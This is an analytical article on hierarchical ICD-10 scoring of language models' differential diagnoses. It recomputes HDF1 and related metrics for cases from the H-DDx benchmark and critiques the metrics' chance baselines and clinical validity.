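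Lim and colleagues apply these formulas to whole differentials and call the result Hierarchical DDx F1 (HDF1). For each patient, they pool the nodes of all the diseases on a list, count each node once, and calculate precision and recall. They then average each measure across patients and combine the two averages into F1. Kiritchenko and colleagues instead add up the nodes of all cases before dividing, as does HiClass, an open-source software library. Their method gives a patient with 24 diseases in the differential more influence than a patient with three, while HDF1 weights the two patients equally.

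### The bronchiectasis case, node by node

Lim and colleagues illustrate HDF1 with a 48-year-old woman who has cystic fibrosis and rheumatoid arthritis. Her reference diagnosis is bronchiectasis, and her reference differential has five diseases. Together they produce 13 nodes:

| Reference disease | Nodes it adds |
|---|---|
| Bronchitis (J40) | J00-J99, J40-J47, J40 |
| Bronchiectasis (J47) | J47 |
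| Acute pulmonary oedema (J81.0) | J80-J84, J81, J81.0 |
| Pulmonary neoplasm (C34) | C00-D49, C30-C39, C34 |
| Tuberculosis (A15) | A00-B99, A15-A19, A15 |

Bronchiectasis adds only one node because bronchitis has already supplied its chapter and block.

GPT-4o named bronchiectasis, but MediPhi, a small model trained for medicine, did not. The next table shows how many nodes each answer adds to its model's set.

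| Model | Answer | Nodes in the reference | Other nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Bronchiectasis (J47) | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | COPD (J44.9) | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | Infectious pneumonia (J16.8) | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | Pulmonary haemorrhage (R04.89) | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Pulmonary embolism (I26) | 0 | 3 |
| MediPhi | Bronchitis (J40) | 3 | 0 |
| MediPhi | Pneumonia (J18) | 0 | 2 |
| MediPhi | Tuberculosis (A15-A19) | 2 | 0 |
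| MediPhi | Lung cancer (C34.90) | 3 | 2 |
| MediPhi | Pulmonary embolism (I26) | 0 | 3 |

GPT-4o has 16 nodes and shares 3 with the reference, which has 13, so its F1 is 2 × 3 ÷ (16 + 13) = 6/29, or 0.207. MediPhi has 15 and shares 8, so its F1 is 2 × 8 ÷ (15 + 13) = 16/28, or 0.571. Both match the published scores.

Lim and colleagues present this as a case in which the hierarchy rewards near misses, since MediPhi's pneumonia and bronchitis are in the same chapter as bronchiectasis. But bronchitis is in the reference differential itself, so only pneumonia is a near miss. It earns no credit, because bronchitis already matches the respiratory chapter, and pneumonia's two other nodes lower MediPhi's precision. Without pneumonia on the list, MediPhi would have scored 16/26, or 0.615.

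The same thing happens with GPT-4o. COPD is in the same block as bronchitis and bronchiectasis, which is as close as different categories can be, but it adds no shared node because GPT-4o's correct answer already received credit for that block.

MediPhi leads mostly because of the choice of reference. In a flat comparison of disease names, with lung cancer accepted for pulmonary neoplasm, three of MediPhi's five diseases match the reference differential and one of GPT-4o's does. The F1 scores are 0.6 and 0.2, a slightly wider gap than under HDF1. If bronchiectasis alone is the reference, GPT-4o scores higher under the hierarchical formula, with 6/19 (0.316) against MediPhi's 4/18 (0.222).

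The hierarchy does help when codes are inconsistent. The mapping program gave MediPhi's "tuberculosis" the block A15-A19, while the reference has the category A15. It gave "lung cancer" the code C34.90, while the reference has C34. If only identical codes counted, both answers would be marked wrong and the two models would tie at 0.2. Counting shared ancestors restores most of the credit MediPhi would otherwise lose.

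A near miss can earn credit under HDF1 when no other answer covers the same branch. In another published case, a 62-year-old woman with osteoporosis and severe chest pain had a reference diagnosis of spontaneous rib fracture (S22.9). MedGemma-27B, Google's medical model, suggested "rib fracture", which the program coded as S22.3. That was the only injury on MedGemma's list, and it shares three of its four nodes with the reference. It raised the model's score from 0.357 to 0.5, while the exact code would have raised it to 0.563.

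### Longer codes carry more weight

The number of nodes also depends on code length. A wrong answer from an unrelated chapter adds three nodes if its code has three characters, four if it has four and five if it has five. In GPT-4o's list, pulmonary haemorrhage adds five wrong nodes and pulmonary embolism adds three, although neither is in the reference differential. The difference comes from how finely ICD-10 divides each condition and the level at which the mapping program stopped.

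The effect on the score is modest but large enough to matter when comparing similar models. The US version also has a five-character code for pulmonary embolism, I26.99. If the program had chosen that code for MediPhi, the same wrong answer would have produced a score of 0.533 instead of 0.571.

Even a correct answer loses credit if its code is longer than the reference's. The code for MediPhi's answer of lung cancer adds two nodes that the reference doesn't have, C34.9 and C34.90. With the shorter code C34, MediPhi would have scored 0.615.

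Some diseases in the reference list count more than others. A model that finds bronchitis but misses bronchiectasis loses only one of the 13 nodes, because the two diseases share a block, while a model that misses tuberculosis loses three. MediPhi therefore loses less for missing bronchiectasis, the patient's final diagnosis, than it would for missing tuberculosis, which she didn't have.

A scorer could shorten every code to three characters before counting. GPT-4o would then score 0.25 and MediPhi 0.64. This removes the penalty for long codes, but it also makes influenza with pneumonia (J11.0) identical to influenza without it (J11.1).

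### Counting a node more than once

HDF1 counts the respiratory chapter once, whether a list contains one respiratory disease or five, so near misses lose their credit. *CoPHE* (count-preserving hierarchical evaluation, 2021) avoids the problem by recording how many codes on each list belong under a node. It is meant for tasks in which a program assigns many labels to one text, such as coding a hospital record.

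At each node, the number of matches is the smaller of the prediction's count and the reference's count. Extra diseases in the prediction are false positives, and extra diseases in the reference are misses. In the bronchiectasis case, GPT-4o and the reference each list three respiratory diseases, which gives three matches at the chapter level instead of one. Two of the three are in the block J40-J47 in both lists, which gives two more matches. The match on bronchiectasis adds one, for a total of six.

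Counted this way, the reference has 16 entries in the tree, GPT-4o has 19 and MediPhi has 16. GPT-4o's F1 rises to 12/35, or 0.343, while MediPhi has nine matches and scores 18/32, or 0.563. The gap shrinks from 0.36 to 0.22, mainly because GPT-4o gets credit for being close. Leaving out COPD would lower GPT-4o's score to 0.258, whereas under HDF1 it would have raised the score.

Counting the diseases in each chapter also penalizes a model for padding its list. Suppose the reference contains only influenza and a model lists five respiratory diseases. Comparing the sets of chapters gives perfect precision, because both lists contain only the respiratory chapter. Comparing counts gives a chapter-level precision of 0.2, because only one of the five diseases can be matched to the reference.

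For differentials, keeping the counts seems closer to what Lim and colleagues set out to measure. But it doesn't solve the problem of code length, because a five-character code still adds five entries.

### Distance and information content

Older measures compare two codes directly. The simplest counts the steps along the shortest path between them. In the ICD-10 tree, J11.1 is four steps from J10.0, because the path goes up two levels to their common block and down two. J11.1 is six steps from J06.9 and eight from the migraine code G43.9, because the path to G43.9 runs through the root.

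Kosmopoulos and colleagues give a general version:

distance = sum of the weights of the steps on the path

If every weight is 1, the distance between two codes is the number of steps between them in the tree. Kiritchenko and colleagues object to this count because it ignores depth. Two neighbouring chapters are two steps apart, and so are J11.0 and J11.1, although confusing the chapters is a much bigger mistake. Larger weights near the top of the tree would correct this.

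Wu-Palmer similarity takes depth into account. In the formula, c is the lowest common ancestor of the codes a and b, and depth is the number of steps from the root:

Wu-Palmer = 2 × depth(c) ÷ (depth(a) + depth(b))

For J11.1 and J10.0, this is 2 × 2 ÷ (4 + 4) = 0.5, the same as their hierarchical F1. The two measures always agree for a single pair of codes in a simple tree, because a code's depth equals the number of nodes in its set, excluding the root. They can differ for whole lists and in vocabularies such as Mondo, where a disease may have several parents.

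All these measures give steps at the same depth the same weight, wherever they are in the tree. Resnik and Lin similarity instead use how common each category is. A category's information content is −log p, where p is the share of all diagnoses that belong to it or its descendants. Rare categories have higher information content, so sharing one is stronger evidence that two diagnoses are alike than sharing a common one.

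- Resnik = information content of c
- Lin = 2 × information content of c ÷ (information content of a + information content of b)

Here c is the common ancestor with the highest information content. Lim and colleagues' breakdown of reference differentials gives rough values. The respiratory chapter has 532 of the 2,140 entries, about a quarter, so its information content is about 2 bits, using base-2 logarithms. The chapter on muscles, bones and connective tissue has 27 entries and about 6.3 bits.

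Suppose the influenza and pneumonia block has 4 bits, J11.1 has 6, J10.0 has 8 and J06.9 has 4. These four values are invented, but they are enough to compare the formulas:

| Answer, with influenza as reference | Steps apart | Dr. Assistant | Wu-Palmer and hierarchical F1 | Resnik | Lin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu (J11.1) | 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 6 | 1.00 |
| Influenza A pneumonia (J10.0) | 4 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 4 | 0.57 |
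| Viral upper respiratory infection (J06.9) | 6 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Migraine (G43.9) | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All the formulas give the same order, but the credit for an upper respiratory infection doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 depending on the choice.

Resnik similarity is a poor fit for grading because the score for an exact match varies by disease. In this example, a correct answer of influenza scores 6 bits, but a wrong answer would score more if it and the correct disease were both in the musculoskeletal chapter. Kiritchenko and colleagues criticise a closely related measure for giving many pairs the same score because they share an ancestor. Under Resnik similarity, asthma and a collapsed lung would both score 2 bits against influenza.

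Lin similarity fixes the first problem, since an exact match always scores 1. But the score still depends on where the frequencies come from, so the same pair of diagnoses could score differently with figures from a children's hospital than with figures from DDXPlus.

Resnik similarity is better suited to searching for a diagnosis than to scoring one. *Learning to Fuse LLMs with Ontology Rankers for Rare-Disease Diagnosis* (2026) uses it in programs that rank up to 8,553 candidate diseases from a patient's coded symptoms. Only the order matters there, so the measure's lack of a fixed maximum does no harm.

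### From pairs of codes to whole lists

A measure that compares two codes needs a further rule for comparing two lists. Dr. Assistant matches each disease to the closest one in the other list, even if that one is already matched to another disease. Kosmopoulos and colleagues describe the alternatives as a pairing problem, in which the scorer looks for the set of pairs with the lowest total error. The scorer can limit how many matches a disease may have and leave a disease unpaired if every possible match is too far away.

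In the bronchiectasis case, Dr. Assistant's rule gives MediPhi's "bronchitis" 1.0 against bronchitis and another 0.4 against bronchiectasis. If each disease can have only one partner, "bronchitis" can't get both scores, and MediPhi's F1 falls from 0.48 to 0.44. GPT-4o's stays at 0.32.

Kosmopoulos and colleagues found that no hierarchical measure was in wide use, which made it hard to compare systems across studies. They advise, in effect, checking how a measure behaves in the situations a dataset contains. For differentials, the pairing of long lists matters most. When two routes connect the same diseases, as can happen in a vocabulary such as Mondo, the researchers suggest using the shorter one.

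The next table applies the main rules to GPT-4o's and MediPhi's lists. It treats MediPhi's A15-A19 as a match at the block level.

| Rule | Reference | GPT-4o | MediPhi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-5 accuracy | Bronchiectasis only | 1 | 0 |
| Hierarchical F1 | Bronchiectasis only | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| F1 on disease names | Five diseases | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| F1 on identical codes | Five diseases | 0.20 | 0.20 |
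| F1 on chapters | Five diseases | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| Dr. Assistant's points, best match | Five diseases | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| HDF1 | Five diseases | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Hierarchical F1 with counts | Five diseases | 0.34 | 0.56 |

GPT-4o scores higher than MediPhi only when bronchiectasis is the only reference diagnosis. Against the full differential, the two tie when only identical codes count, and MediPhi scores higher under every other rule. Its lead ranges from 0.16 with Dr. Assistant's points to 0.53 when matching by chapter.

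## What changed when language models were scored with a hierarchy?

The bronchiectasis patient, for whom MediPhi outscored GPT-4o, was one of 730 patients in the H-DDx experiment. Across all 730, MediPhi ranked 20th of 22 models on top-5 accuracy but second on HDF1. Lim and colleagues conclude that flat metrics undervalue models trained for medicine. But top-5 accuracy and HDF1 differ in more than the use of a hierarchy, and a model can earn some of the credit a hierarchy gives without reading the case.

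### Twenty-two models, ranked twice

The team chose the 730 cases to match the mix of diseases in DDXPlus as a whole. Each model received the patient's age, sex and findings and returned five diagnoses, most probable first. Half of the models were proprietary and half were open, and all date from 2024 or 2025. The team tested them without extended reasoning, so "GPT-5" here means the chat version.

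For top-5 accuracy, GPT-4o acted as the judge. It saw a predicted diagnosis next to the reference diagnosis and answered yes or no. For HDF1, a program compared the codes of all five answers with the codes of the whole reference differential. These are the results for 12 of the models:

| Model | Top-5 accuracy | Rank | HDF1 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.839 | 1 | 0.367 | 1 |
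| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.836 | 2 | 0.338 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.832 | 3 | 0.348 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.804 | 4 | 0.350 | 3 |
| GPT-5 (chat) | 0.783 | 7 | 0.345 | 6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.777 | 8 | 0.322 | 18 |
| MedGemma-27B | 0.765 | 11 | 0.331 | 10 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.746 | 15 | 0.323 | 17 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.672 | 19 | 0.329 | 13 |
| MediPhi | 0.666 | 20 | 0.353 | 2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.655 | 21 | 0.319 | 20 |
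| Gemma3-4B | 0.608 | 22 | 0.289 | 22 |

The HDF1 scores of the ten models in 10th to 19th place are within 0.01 of one another, so Qwen3-235B's fall from 8th to 18th matters less than it seems to. Apart from MediPhi, the two rankings mostly agree. Their rank correlation (1 for identical orders, near 0 for unrelated ones) is 0.64 for all 22 models and 0.81 without MediPhi.

Lim and colleagues give no confidence intervals. With 730 cases, the margin of error for top-5 accuracy is about three percentage points, so the first three models are practically tied. The margin for HDF1 depends on how much scores vary from patient to patient. If the standard deviation were 0.15, the margin would be about 0.011, which is larger than MediPhi's 0.003 lead over GPT-4o. Because both models answered the same cases, comparing them patient by patient would be a more sensitive test.

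### How much did medical training help?

MediPhi and MedGemma are the only medical models in the experiment, which also includes the general models they were built from. MediPhi scored 0.034 higher than Phi-3.5-mini in HDF1 and 1.1 points higher in top-5 accuracy. MedGemma scored 0.009 higher than Gemma3-27B in HDF1 and 1.9 points higher in top-5 accuracy. The effect of MedGemma's medical training was therefore already visible in top-5 accuracy, the flat metric, and changing the metric moved its rank by only one place, so only MediPhi supports the claim about specialised models.

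Lim and colleagues also break the HDF1 scores down by ICD-10 chapter. The changes below are in points out of 100.

| Chapter | Patients | MediPhi against its base model | MedGemma against its base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory | 532 | +5.66 | −2.50 |
| Circulatory | 454 | +0.84 | +0.69 |
| Infections | 248 | −3.44 | −0.02 |
| Nervous system | 189 | −0.77 | −2.81 |
| Injury and poisoning | 168 | −1.28 | +1.06 |
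| Blood | 149 | +10.15 | +3.55 |
| Digestive | 121 | +8.07 | −4.15 |
| Mental disorders | 114 | +2.52 | +2.26 |
| Tumours | 111 | +1.91 | −0.46 |

MediPhi improved in six chapters and MedGemma in four. MediPhi's gain in the respiratory chapter matters most for its overall rank because that chapter has the most patients. On a benchmark with more infections or neurological disease, the same training might not have helped MediPhi much.

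When Lim and colleagues scored each level of the tree separately, every model did worse at the more specific levels. Typical scores were about 60% for chapters, 40% for blocks, 30% for categories and 10% to 20% for subcategories. The researchers take this as a sign that the models often get the broad clinical picture right when they miss the exact disease.

Some of this fall is automatic, because two lists that share a category also share its block and chapter. The figure for subcategories is especially hard to interpret because only 6 of the 20 reference codes in the four published cases go below the three-character level, while the models' answers often do. For example, if the reference is C34, a correct answer of "lung cancer", coded C34.90, has nothing to match at the lowest level.

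### Three changes at once

Between top-5 accuracy and HDF1, Lim and colleagues changed the reference, the matcher and the metric. MediPhi's rise could come from any of them.

The reference changed from one disease to a differential. In the bronchiectasis case, this was enough to put MediPhi ahead of GPT-4o, because MediPhi had named three of the five reference diseases and GPT-4o only one. There is a good argument for the change. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026), which cites H-DDx, recommends judging a differential by the information available when the doctor made it rather than by the diagnosis confirmed later. But a scorer can follow that advice with an ordinary flat F1.

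Hierarchical scoring matched diagnoses using a table of codes instead of GPT-4o as a judge. For the daycare worker with an upper respiratory tract infection (URTI), GPT-4o had accepted Gemma3-4B's answer, "acute pharyngitis", as the same diagnosis and counted it as a hit. In the code hierarchy, the two diagnoses share only a block.

Changing only the matching method can change how models rank. In *MedReaMM*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on 625 published cases with medical images and matched the same answers in two ways. One required an identical code in ICD-11, the successor to ICD-10, and the other required a SapBERT similarity of at least 0.85. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o had nearly equal top-5 accuracies under code matching (52.6% and 52.5%), but GPT-4o scored higher under similarity matching (45.3% versus 38.1%).

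MediPhi may also have an advantage with codes. Corbeil, Dada and colleagues (2025) built it by merging several specialist models, one of which was trained on 206,000 web pages about ICD and drug codes. In *A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data*, they report a 44% relative improvement on ICD-10 coding.

A model with this training might write disease names that resemble ICD-10 titles and therefore map to short, general codes. That would help under HDF1, where a long wrong code lowers the score more than a short one. In the bronchiectasis case, four of MediPhi's five answers received a three-character code or a whole block, compared with two of GPT-4o's. One list is weak evidence, but the average code length for each model would show whether the pattern holds across cases.

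Two intermediate scores would separate the three changes:

| Score | Matcher | Reference | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-5 accuracy (published) | GPT-4o judge | Reference diagnosis | Match only |
| Flat F1, one disease | Codes | Reference diagnosis | Match only |
| Flat F1, whole list | Codes | Reference differential | Match only |
| HDF1 (published) | Codes | Reference differential | Shared ancestors |

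Each row differs from the one above it in one respect, not counting the second row's switch from accuracy to F1. With one reference disease and five different answers, F1 is always a third of top-5 accuracy, so the switch doesn't change how the models rank.

If MediPhi were already near the top in the third row, the change of reference or matcher would explain its rise, and the hierarchy would have added little. If it jumped only in the last row, Lim and colleagues would be right about the metric. Requiring identical codes is strict, so it would be worth repeating the two middle rows with every code cut to three characters. The team already has the lists and the codes, so none of this requires new answers from the models.

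### Reaching the right chapter by luck

The three changes affect how the models compare with one another. Interpreting a chapter-level score of 60% is a separate problem. An older study illustrates it more simply because each patient has one reference diagnosis.

In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models*, Chiu, Ko and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Bard, Anthropic's Claude 2 and OpenAI's GPT-4 for five diagnoses on each of 104 difficult cases from Massachusetts General Hospital. They counted a case as correct if any of the five matched the final diagnosis.

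| Model | Right category | Right chapter | Answers in the right chapter, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | 27.9% | 65.4% | 1.2 |
| Claude 2 | 30.8% | 66.3% | 1.4 |
| GPT-4 | 31.7% | 71.2% | 1.4 |

Chiu and colleagues report a statistically significant rise in accuracy from category to chapter, but accuracy can't fall when the target gets broader. They infer from the chapter scores that the models can "integrate and reason across complex clinical findings". But the models tended to put two or three of their five diagnoses in one chapter, and this cluster was often unrelated to the final diagnosis.

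One patient had a high-grade B-cell lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. GPT-4 got chapter-level credit for its only answer in the chapter on tumours, a code for secondary cancer of unspecified site. Bard gave three answers in that chapter, including unspecified lymphoma and liver cancer. All of these answers counted equally towards chapter accuracy, although unspecified lymphoma is close to the correct diagnosis and liver cancer is not.

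A list of five has five chances to hit a large target. If each answer independently had a 20% chance of being in the right chapter, the chance that at least one was would be:

1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ = 0.67

Five different chapters picked at random from the 22 would include the right one 23% of the time. A guesser who knows which chapters are most common can do much better. In the cases used by Chiu and colleagues, the five most common chapters account for 20, 19, 11, 9 and 8 patients, or 67 of the 104. Giving every patient the same list, with one disease from each of these chapters, would be right at the chapter level 64.4% of the time, which is one patient fewer than Bard's 65.4%.

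The baseline in that comparison is slightly too high, because the models' lists covered fewer chapters. A list with two or three diagnoses in one chapter covers at most three or four chapters, and the best fixed list of four would reach 57%. GPT-4's 71% is well above this, so it probably did extract some information from the case histories, but much less than the rise from 32% to 71% suggests.

### A baseline for H-DDx

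A similar calculation is possible for H-DDx. The appendix gives the number of patients whose reference differential includes each chapter, with respiratory diseases, circulatory diseases and infections at the top. (The heading of the breakdown says "diagnosis", but the text calls the figures patient counts. That fits better, because each published case has five reference diseases and the figures add up to fewer than three per patient.)

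Suppose a program gives every patient the same five diseases, all from those three chapters. Pooled over the 730 patients, the result at the chapter level would be:

- precision = (532 + 454 + 248) ÷ (3 × 730) = 0.56
- recall = (532 + 454 + 248) ÷ 2,140 = 0.58
- F1 = 0.57

The language models scored about 0.60. Lim and colleagues average over patients instead of pooling them, which could change the baseline a little, and the fixed list has the advantage of being chosen with the mix of diseases already known. Even so, a chapter-level score near 0.60 is weak evidence that a model understood the patient's case.

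Lucky matches also affect the full HDF1 score. In the fourth published case, a man with lupus, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.171 and Gemma3-12B 0.121, although neither named the disease. Lim and colleagues credit GPT-4o-mini with better judgement because it suggested related autoimmune conditions. But GPT-4o-mini also gained a matching node by suggesting chronic fatigue syndrome, because the reference list included acute dystonia (a type of muscle spasm), which is in the same chapter. Gemma3-12B gained one because hypertension is in the same chapter as a heart attack. Without credit for these two matches, the scores would be 0.114 and 0.061.

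The sample answer in the prompt provides another baseline. Lim and colleagues included it to show the required format, and it lists pneumonia, bronchitis, influenza, URTI and asthma. The next table shows what a model would score by copying this list regardless of the patient, assuming that the mapping program codes asthma as J45.

| Case | Copied sample | Lower-scoring model | Higher-scoring model |
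|---|---|---|---|
| Bronchiectasis | 0.25 | 0.21 (GPT-4o) | 0.57 (MediPhi) |
| Rib fracture | 0.23 | 0.19 (Gemma3-27B) | 0.50 (MedGemma-27B) |
| URTI | 0.80 | 0.19 (Gemma3-4B) | 0.77 (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| Lupus | 0 | 0.12 (Gemma3-12B) | 0.17 (GPT-4o-mini) |

The copied list beats the lower-scoring model in the bronchiectasis and rib fracture cases. It beats both models in the URTI case, where it happens to contain four of the five reference diseases. Its HDF1 over the four cases is 0.32, within the range of the 22 real models' scores. Lim and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate contrasts, so the result may not hold for all 730 cases. Checking would take a few minutes.

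The sample may also have influenced the answers. MediPhi's list for the bronchiectasis patient includes pneumonia and bronchitis, the first two names in the sample, though both are also sensible guesses for a patient with lung disease. Repeating the test with a sample answer from another field of medicine would show whether the original sample had influenced any model's answers.

### What a proper baseline needs

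Researchers who classify photographs of the sea floor have met the same problem. *Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification with Missing Information for Benthic Habitat Imagery* (2024) recommends a random baseline as one of the first steps in interpreting a hierarchical score. The baseline's score depends on the shape of the tree. *GHiML* (2026) explains that choosing any node also activates all its ancestors, so even a random model selects the upper nodes disproportionately often. In ICD-10, for example, guessing any disease in the respiratory chapter also selects the chapter itself.

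*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) calls a metric "chance corrected" if the best score a random guesser can expect has a known limit that depends only on the number of classes. HDF1 isn't chance corrected, because a random guesser's expected score also depends on the mix of patients and the length of the codes.

For differentials, shuffling is probably the most useful baseline. The scorer takes the lists a model has already written, gives each one to a different patient at random, calculates the score, and repeats this many times. The shuffled lists keep the model's favourite diseases and its typical code lengths, so the average shows what it can score from habit alone. The real score can then be put on a scale where 0 means no better than habit and 1 means perfect:

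corrected score = (score − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline)

A score of 0.60 with a baseline of 0.57 gives a corrected score of 0.07. A shuffled baseline for H-DDx might be lower than the fixed list's 0.57 and would differ from model to model. It could also help explain MediPhi's rank. If MediPhi tends to list common respiratory diseases regardless of the patient, its shuffled score should be unusually high.

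### Newer models and real patients

In their poster for H-DDx, Lim and colleagues list tests on real patient records and comparisons with physicians' evaluations as future work. The nearest thing to a follow-up on real records is *ClinEnv*, by Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), which used 3,509 hospital admissions from MIMIC-IV. Seven models questioned simulated sources, such as a nurse and a laboratory, before committing to diagnoses and treatments. The researchers mapped the diagnoses to codes much as Lim and colleagues did.

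Their version of HDF1 scores pairs of diagnoses. An algorithm matches each predicted diagnosis with one reference diagnosis to maximize the total score, and scores each pair by its hierarchical F1. This prevents near misses from earning nothing because another answer has already covered the branch. Models were also told how many diagnoses to give, so list length could not affect their scores.

GPT-5.4 had the highest diagnosis score, 0.511, followed by its two smaller versions at 0.448 and 0.438. Four open models scored between 0.362 and 0.386. Because these scores average partial credit, a score near 0.5 doesn't show how many diagnoses were exactly right.

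These figures aren't comparable with those for DDXPlus, because the formula, patients and task all differ. They also need their own baseline, because hospital patients often have several related conditions and an algorithm that looks for the best pairing will find any chance matches. The evaluation included no medical models, so the results can't show whether a hierarchy favours specialist models.

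Lu and colleagues conclude that models recover diagnoses far more reliably than they manage patients. GPT-5.4 scored 0.51 on diagnosis and 0.17 on management. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, because a diagnosis gets partial credit for being in the right chapter, while a medication gets no credit if the model chooses the wrong action, such as starting a drug that the doctors stopped.

*Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records* reports both a strict and a lenient result for Chinese hospital patients. GPT-4's strict accuracy was 71.7%, and its F1 was 0.881 when partly correct answers counted as correct. But here, too, both the matching rule and the measure changed, the latter from accuracy to F1.

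*GuideSkill* (2026) uses a judge model that must answer "yes" if two diagnoses belong to the same three-character ICD-10 category, even if the subtypes differ. This defines how specific a match must be, but it relies on the judge model having memorized the categories. Chouayfati and colleagues propose measuring the distance between ICD-10 codes in MTDiag, but they leave comparing models to later work.

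## Does closeness in a disease tree mean clinical closeness?

Partial credit for a near miss makes sense only if diseases that are close in the ICD-10 tree are also clinically close. Clinical closeness could mean that doctors easily confuse the diseases, or that the diseases need the same treatment. WHO designed ICD-10 for statistics, so its tree doesn't necessarily reflect either kind of closeness.

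### The case for ICD-10

ICD-10 is public, changes slowly and is used in hospitals around the world. WHO calls it a "reference classification", which means countries have officially agreed on it for international reporting. Two teams using the same edition will calculate the same distance between two codes, but they would get different distances if they used different embedding models.

Lim and colleagues also argue on medical grounds that diseases in the same branch typically share an anatomical system, a disease mechanism or a cause. Which of these they share depends on the branch, because ICD-10 groups some diseases by organ and others by cause.

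Evidence from a different task suggests that the tree contains useful medical information. *Hierarchical Modeling of ICD Codes in EHR Foundation Models* (Thukral, Kang and colleagues, 2026) trained two kinds of model on the diagnosis codes in MIMIC-IV and used them to predict whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days and whether the next admission would be an emergency. Adding levels of the code hierarchy improved the predictions in 26 of 28 comparisons, but the gains were modest. For 30-day returns, the best version of one model raised the AUROC from 0.681 to 0.692, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

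However, predicting an admission is different from judging a diagnosis. Emphysema and lung cancer may both make a return to hospital more likely, but they need different treatments.

The same study also found that codes are much more alike within some chapters than within others. One of its models learned a representation of each code from the diagnoses that patients tend to have together. Before the team added the hierarchy, the average similarity between two codes in the same chapter was 0.48 for symptoms and 0.05 for injuries. The scoring formulas still give equal credit for a match on either chapter.

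### Some chapters follow the cause, others the organ

Pneumonia, tuberculosis and pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) can all cause coughing, chest pain and shortness of breath. ICD-10 puts pneumonia with respiratory diseases, tuberculosis with infections and pulmonary embolism with circulatory diseases. If a patient has pneumonia (J18), answering tuberculosis or pulmonary embolism gets a hierarchical F1 of 0. Answering nasal polyps (J33) gets 0.33, because ICD-10 also puts them with respiratory diseases.

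The NHS Data Dictionary's *International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10)* gives the general rule behind this. Some chapters cover "special groups", such as epidemic diseases, developmental diseases and injuries. When a diagnosis fits both a special group and a chapter for a part of the body, coders must choose the special group. Tuberculosis of the lung follows this rule, but influenza and most kinds of pneumonia are exceptions.

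In ICD-11, WHO allows a disease to have more than one parent. For example, pneumonia falls under both lung infections, for its site, and infectious diseases, for its cause, according to PrivacyTools' *ICD 11*, a copy of the Wikipedia article. The statistical version gives each disease one main place but marks the other places it could belong with "gray nodes", according to Oxford IHTM's *The ICD-11 Foundation and Linearization*.

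If ICD-10 also linked pneumonia to the chapter on infections, its score against tuberculosis would rise from 0 to 2 × 1 ÷ (4 + 3) = 0.29. Pulmonary embolism would still score 0. A vocabulary with more kinds of links, such as SNOMED CT, might connect all three, and Lim and colleagues plan to try it. But every extra parent gives unrelated diseases another way to match by chance.

Another solution is to score site and cause separately. A WHO cancer classification already gives each tumour one code for its location and another for its tissue type and behaviour. With a similar system for infections, a model that answered tuberculosis when the correct diagnosis was pneumonia could get credit for the organ but not the organism.

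The tree can also put diseases too close together. In the WHO version, unstable angina (I20.0) and stable angina (I20.8) are in the same category, so one scores 0.75 against the other. Yet unstable angina is an emergency, while a patient with stable angina can often wait for an outpatient appointment.

### Plausible alternatives are often in different chapters

The four cases that Lim and colleagues publish in full allow a small test of the tree. Each reference differential lists five diseases, which makes ten pairs per case and 40 in all. Both diseases in a pair could plausibly explain the same patient's findings. If the tree grouped the diseases that doctors have to tell apart, most pairs would share at least a chapter.

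| Case | Chapters among the five diseases | Pairs that share a chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Bronchiectasis | 3 | 3 of 10 |
| Rib fracture | 4 | 1 of 10 |
| Upper respiratory tract infection | 2 | 6 of 10 |
| Lupus | 5 | 0 of 10 |

For 30 of the 40 pairs, a model that named one disease when the patient had the other would get no credit.

The full test set shows a similar spread to the four selected cases. The chapter counts for its 730 patients add up to 2,140, an average of 2.9 chapters per differential. This spread is reasonable because chest pain, for example, can come from the heart, the lungs or the ribs, and a doctor has to consider all three. Distance in the tree is therefore a poor guide to whether a wrong diagnosis was reasonable.

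### The lupus case, node by node

The patient in the lupus case is a 46-year-old man with joint pain, mouth ulcers, shortness of breath and fatigue. His reference differential lists lupus, heart attack, anaemia, pulmonary neoplasm and acute dystonia. These five diseases produce 18 nodes.

GPT-4o-mini's answers produce 17 nodes, three of which match the reference: the musculoskeletal chapter, the block M30-M36 within it, and the nervous system chapter. Its score is 2 × 3 ÷ (17 + 18) = 6/35, or 0.171. Gemma3-12B's answers produce 15 nodes, of which only the musculoskeletal and circulatory chapters match. Its score is 2 × 2 ÷ (15 + 18) = 4/33, or 0.121.

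The next table shows what GPT-4o-mini would have scored if it had left out one of its answers.

| Answer left out | Code | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.171 |
| Polymyalgia rheumatica | M35.3 | 0.125 |
| Chronic fatigue syndrome | G93.32 | 0.133 |
| Ankylosing spondylitis | M45 | 0.182 |
| Fibromyalgia | M79.7 | 0.188 |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | M06.9 | 0.188 |

Rheumatoid arthritis is arguably the best of the five answers. Like lupus, it is an autoimmune disease that causes painful joints and fatigue, and doctors often have to distinguish the two. But GPT-4o-mini would have scored higher without it, because other answers already match the musculoskeletal chapter and the rest of the code for rheumatoid arthritis matches nothing.

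Chance matches also raised both models' scores. GPT-4o-mini gained from a match between chronic fatigue syndrome and dystonia, and Gemma3-12B from one between hypertension and heart attack. Without hypertension on its list, Gemma3-12B would have scored only 0.065.

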